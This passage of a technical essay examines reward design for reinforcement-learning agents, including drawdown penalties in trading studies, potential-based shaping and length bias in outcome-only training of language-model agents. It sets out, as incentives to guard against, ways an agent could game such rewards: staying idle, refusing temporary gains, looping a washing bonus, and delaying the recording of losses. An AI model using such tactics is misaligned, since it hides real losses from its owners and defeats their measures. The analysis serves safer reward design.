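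When drawdown is measured in money, the increase penalty adds up to the sum of all losses, whatever their order, because a loss leaves the account's peak unchanged and increases the drawdown by exactly the amount lost. Four losses of 10 give a total penalty of 40 whenever they occur, although, as shown earlier, their timing changes the maximum drawdown. If the penalty uses percentages instead, each loss is divided by the peak at that time, and the peak has no other effect.

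*PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026) uses a percentage version of the increase penalty for an agent that trades a fund tracking the S&P 500. In the main test, which covered 2020 to 2022, the agent gained 27.6 percent with a maximum drawdown of 18.5 percent. Holding the fund gained 17.6 percent with a drawdown of 34.1 percent.

The penalty probably explains little of this improvement. A hand-written rule based on price trends and market volatility determined 60 percent of each position, and the trained agent determined the other 40 percent. The penalty was also small. A 1 percent loss from the peak lowers the reward by about 1 percentage point through the return, and the penalty takes off another 0.05 points in normal markets and at most 0.125 in very volatile ones.

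Duong and Huynh also trained an agent with a level penalty. In the main test it had the smallest drawdown, 9.5 percent, and gained 5.9 percent. But over five training runs with different random seeds, its drawdown averaged 35.5 percent. The same algorithm trained on profit alone averaged 34.1 percent and earned three times as much, so the penalty reduced the return without reducing the drawdown. The seed from the main test was one of the five, but it must have given a different result the second time, because the standard deviation across the five runs was 3.2 points, too small for any of them to have had a drawdown of 9.5 percent.

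Another algorithm, trained only on profit, had the smallest average drawdown over the five seeds, 4.7 percent, but its drawdown in the main test was 34.1 percent. The results are so unstable that a single training run provides almost no evidence about whether a drawdown penalty works.

*Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (Yerra and Allam, 2026) penalised the square of the drawdown level. Its agent traded 30 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index using news ratings from a language model. From 2019 to 2023, the agent gained 190 percent with a maximum drawdown of 42.5 percent, while holding the same stocks in equal amounts gained 244 percent with a maximum drawdown of 36.7 percent.

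Two design details may have contributed to this. The agent's state includes its cash and holdings but not its earlier peak, so the agent received a penalty it couldn't predict from what it observed. The published formula also makes the penalty for one day at a 10 percent drawdown 1,000 times the reward for a 1 percent gain. An agent that optimised this formula well would have kept almost everything in cash, so either the training failed or the published formula differs from the one the researchers used. Without an agent trained without the penalty for comparison, we can't tell what effect the penalty had.

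### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Sometimes a developer wants to speed up learning without changing what the agent should do. *Potential-based shaping*, a technique from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a run of T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

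γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(first state).

If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the total shaping reward depends only on the first state, which the agent doesn't choose. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. As Skalse and Abate note, this preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just which one is best.

If the agent that has to put a clean, dry mug on a desk earned a bonus every time it washed the mug, it could keep collecting reward by dirtying and washing it repeatedly. This loop earns nothing if the bonus is instead the change in potential, where the potential is the share of milestones that currently hold, and there is no discounting. Washing the mug then adds 0.25 to the reward, and dirtying it again subtracts 0.25. At the end, the potential returns to zero, which cancels everything the agent gained from shaping and leaves only the reward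 for the finished task.

Shaping is therefore unsuitable for teaching an agent to avoid drawdowns. If the potential is minus the current drawdown, the shaping rewards in run B are 0, −80, +20, +20 and a final +40 when the run ends, which sum to zero. The increase penalty keeps the penalty of 80 but drops the positive rewards, so it can change the best policy. The added-memory method bases rewards on changes in a running quantity, as shaping does, but omits the final reward that brings the total to zero, so its total equals the objective.

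### What an agent can gain from a drawdown penalty

The easiest way to avoid a drawdown is to do nothing. Suppose the reward is the gain minus λ times the maximum drawdown. An idle account scores 0, run B scores 20 − 80λ and run C scores 20 − 40λ. Doing nothing beats run B once λ exceeds 0.25 and run C once it exceeds 0.5.

Tang and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a simulated spacecraft to maximise its total reward minus the variance of the rewards. The craft stayed in the air until the mission ended, because landing brings a large reward and crashing a large penalty, and either raises the variance. This is only indirect evidence about drawdown penalties, because they would not count a large positive reward against the agent.

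The other incentives follow from the formulas, but neither trading study tests whether agents respond to them. One is to avoid gains that might not last. Suppose an agent with 100 can accept a windfall of 60 that has a 60 percent chance of disappearing at the next step. The account can't fall below 100, and the expected gain is 24. But the expected maximum drawdown is 36, so with λ = 1 the agent gets a higher expected reward by refusing. Under the level penalty, losing a peak reduces the reward even more. Run B's penalty is 180, while the penalty for an account that goes 100, 100, 80, 100, 120 is only 20.

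Penalising the maximum also leaves some later falls unpenalised. Once run C has fallen by 40 and recovered to 100, it can fall to 60 again without further penalty. The agent would then have less reason to be careful after one large fall. Penalising the level or the increases avoids this.

An agent could also delay recording its losses. It might keep unsaleable stock on the books at cost, postpone refunds until the run is over, or save its work less often so that fewer bad versions receive a score. Discounting increases the incentive to delay because later losses count for less. The developer can make this harder by valuing assets independently, at times the agent doesn't control, and by settling outstanding obligations before calculating the last reward.

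### How run length distorts outcome-only training

Path effects can enter training even when the reward depends only on the final outcome. In one common method for training language-model agents, the agent attempts a task several times, and the algorithm compares each outcome with the group average. It then makes actions from better-than-average attempts more likely and actions from worse attempts less likely. To keep the text short enough to process, many systems split each attempt into separate training examples, one per turn, and attach the final outcome to all of them.

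*Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a long attempt can influence training more than a short one. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, one agent attempted the same task twice, succeeding in 14 turns and failing in 50. Of the two attempts, the failure supplied 78.1 percent of the examples and 79.5 percent of the text. It therefore had nearly four times as much influence as the success on both the group average and the training update.

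These two distortions partly cancel. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average over all 64 examples is 0.22 instead of 0.5. The 14 examples from the success are each 0.78 above average and the 50 from the failure are each 0.22 below, so both totals are about 11. If the developer corrects only the average to 0.5, the totals become 7 for the success and 25 for the failure, so the failure outweighs the success.

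This may explain why success rates in ALFWorld fell when Zhang and colleagues corrected only the average. The rate dropped from 74.2 to 61.7 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 73.4 to 38.3 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. When they also gave every attempt equal weight in the update, the rates rose to 81.2 and 82.8 percent. These figures each come from a single training run, but in two more runs of the larger model, making both changes raised the average success rate from 70.3 to 86.3 percent.

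In WebShop's online shopping tasks, where successful and failed episodes have similar lengths, the full correction helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one. The correction therefore seems most useful when episode length correlates with outcome.

Giving attempts unequal weight can also be reasonable. Zhang and colleagues contrast their method with AsyncWebRL, a system for training web agents that deliberately gives longer attempts more weight. Long failures then count more, which encourages the agent to finish sooner.

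In business simulations, the distortion would probably go the other way, because failed runs are shorter. GPT-5.5's two bankrupt runs in E-Commerce Bench, for example, lasted 17 days instead of 365. If each day produced the same amount of text, a bankrupt run paired with a full run would supply less than 5 percent of the pair's training data. An agent trained this way might learn a lot about running an established shop but little about surviving the first month.

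### Training on a measure or saving it for evaluation

Training on a path measure is most justified when a loss during the episode harms someone even if it is later recovered. Rewarding only the closing balance does not discourage losses that the agent is likely to recover. The spacecraft experiment suggests that penalising the harmful quantity directly works better than penalising a rough substitute.

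The argument against rewarding path measures is that training on a measure makes it weaker evidence. A small drawdown suggests careful management if the agent has never trained on drawdown, but otherwise it might also come from staying idle, avoiding peaks or delaying losses. The same doubt applies to RLFTSim, the traffic simulator trained on Waymo's realism score.

Whether to train on a path measure depends largely on who controls the record it is computed from. A bank balance is hard to falsify, so an owner who can't survive a deep fall in the balance should penalize such falls in the reward and include the peak and the worst fall so far in the agent's state. An agent can influence a language model's rating of its work much more easily, so that rating is better kept for evaluation. For a rule the agent must never break, such as selling everything after a 10 percent fall, software that enforces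 the rule is more dependable than any penalty.

A developer who penalizes drawdown during training should also train the same agent without the penalty, repeat both over several seeds, and compare returns as well as drawdowns. The final evaluation should also include something the agent never trained on, such as a log of broken rules or a simulated year with different events.

If developers choose the version of an agent that scores best on an evaluation measure, that score is no longer independent evidence of its performance, even if they never trained on the measure. In the trading experiment by Nägele and colleagues, agents trained on the exact Sharpe ratio averaged 1.35 in the years used to choose between them and 0.51 in the years that followed. The averages cover ten overlapping periods and share nine of their ten calendar years, so differences between market years explain little of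 the drop.
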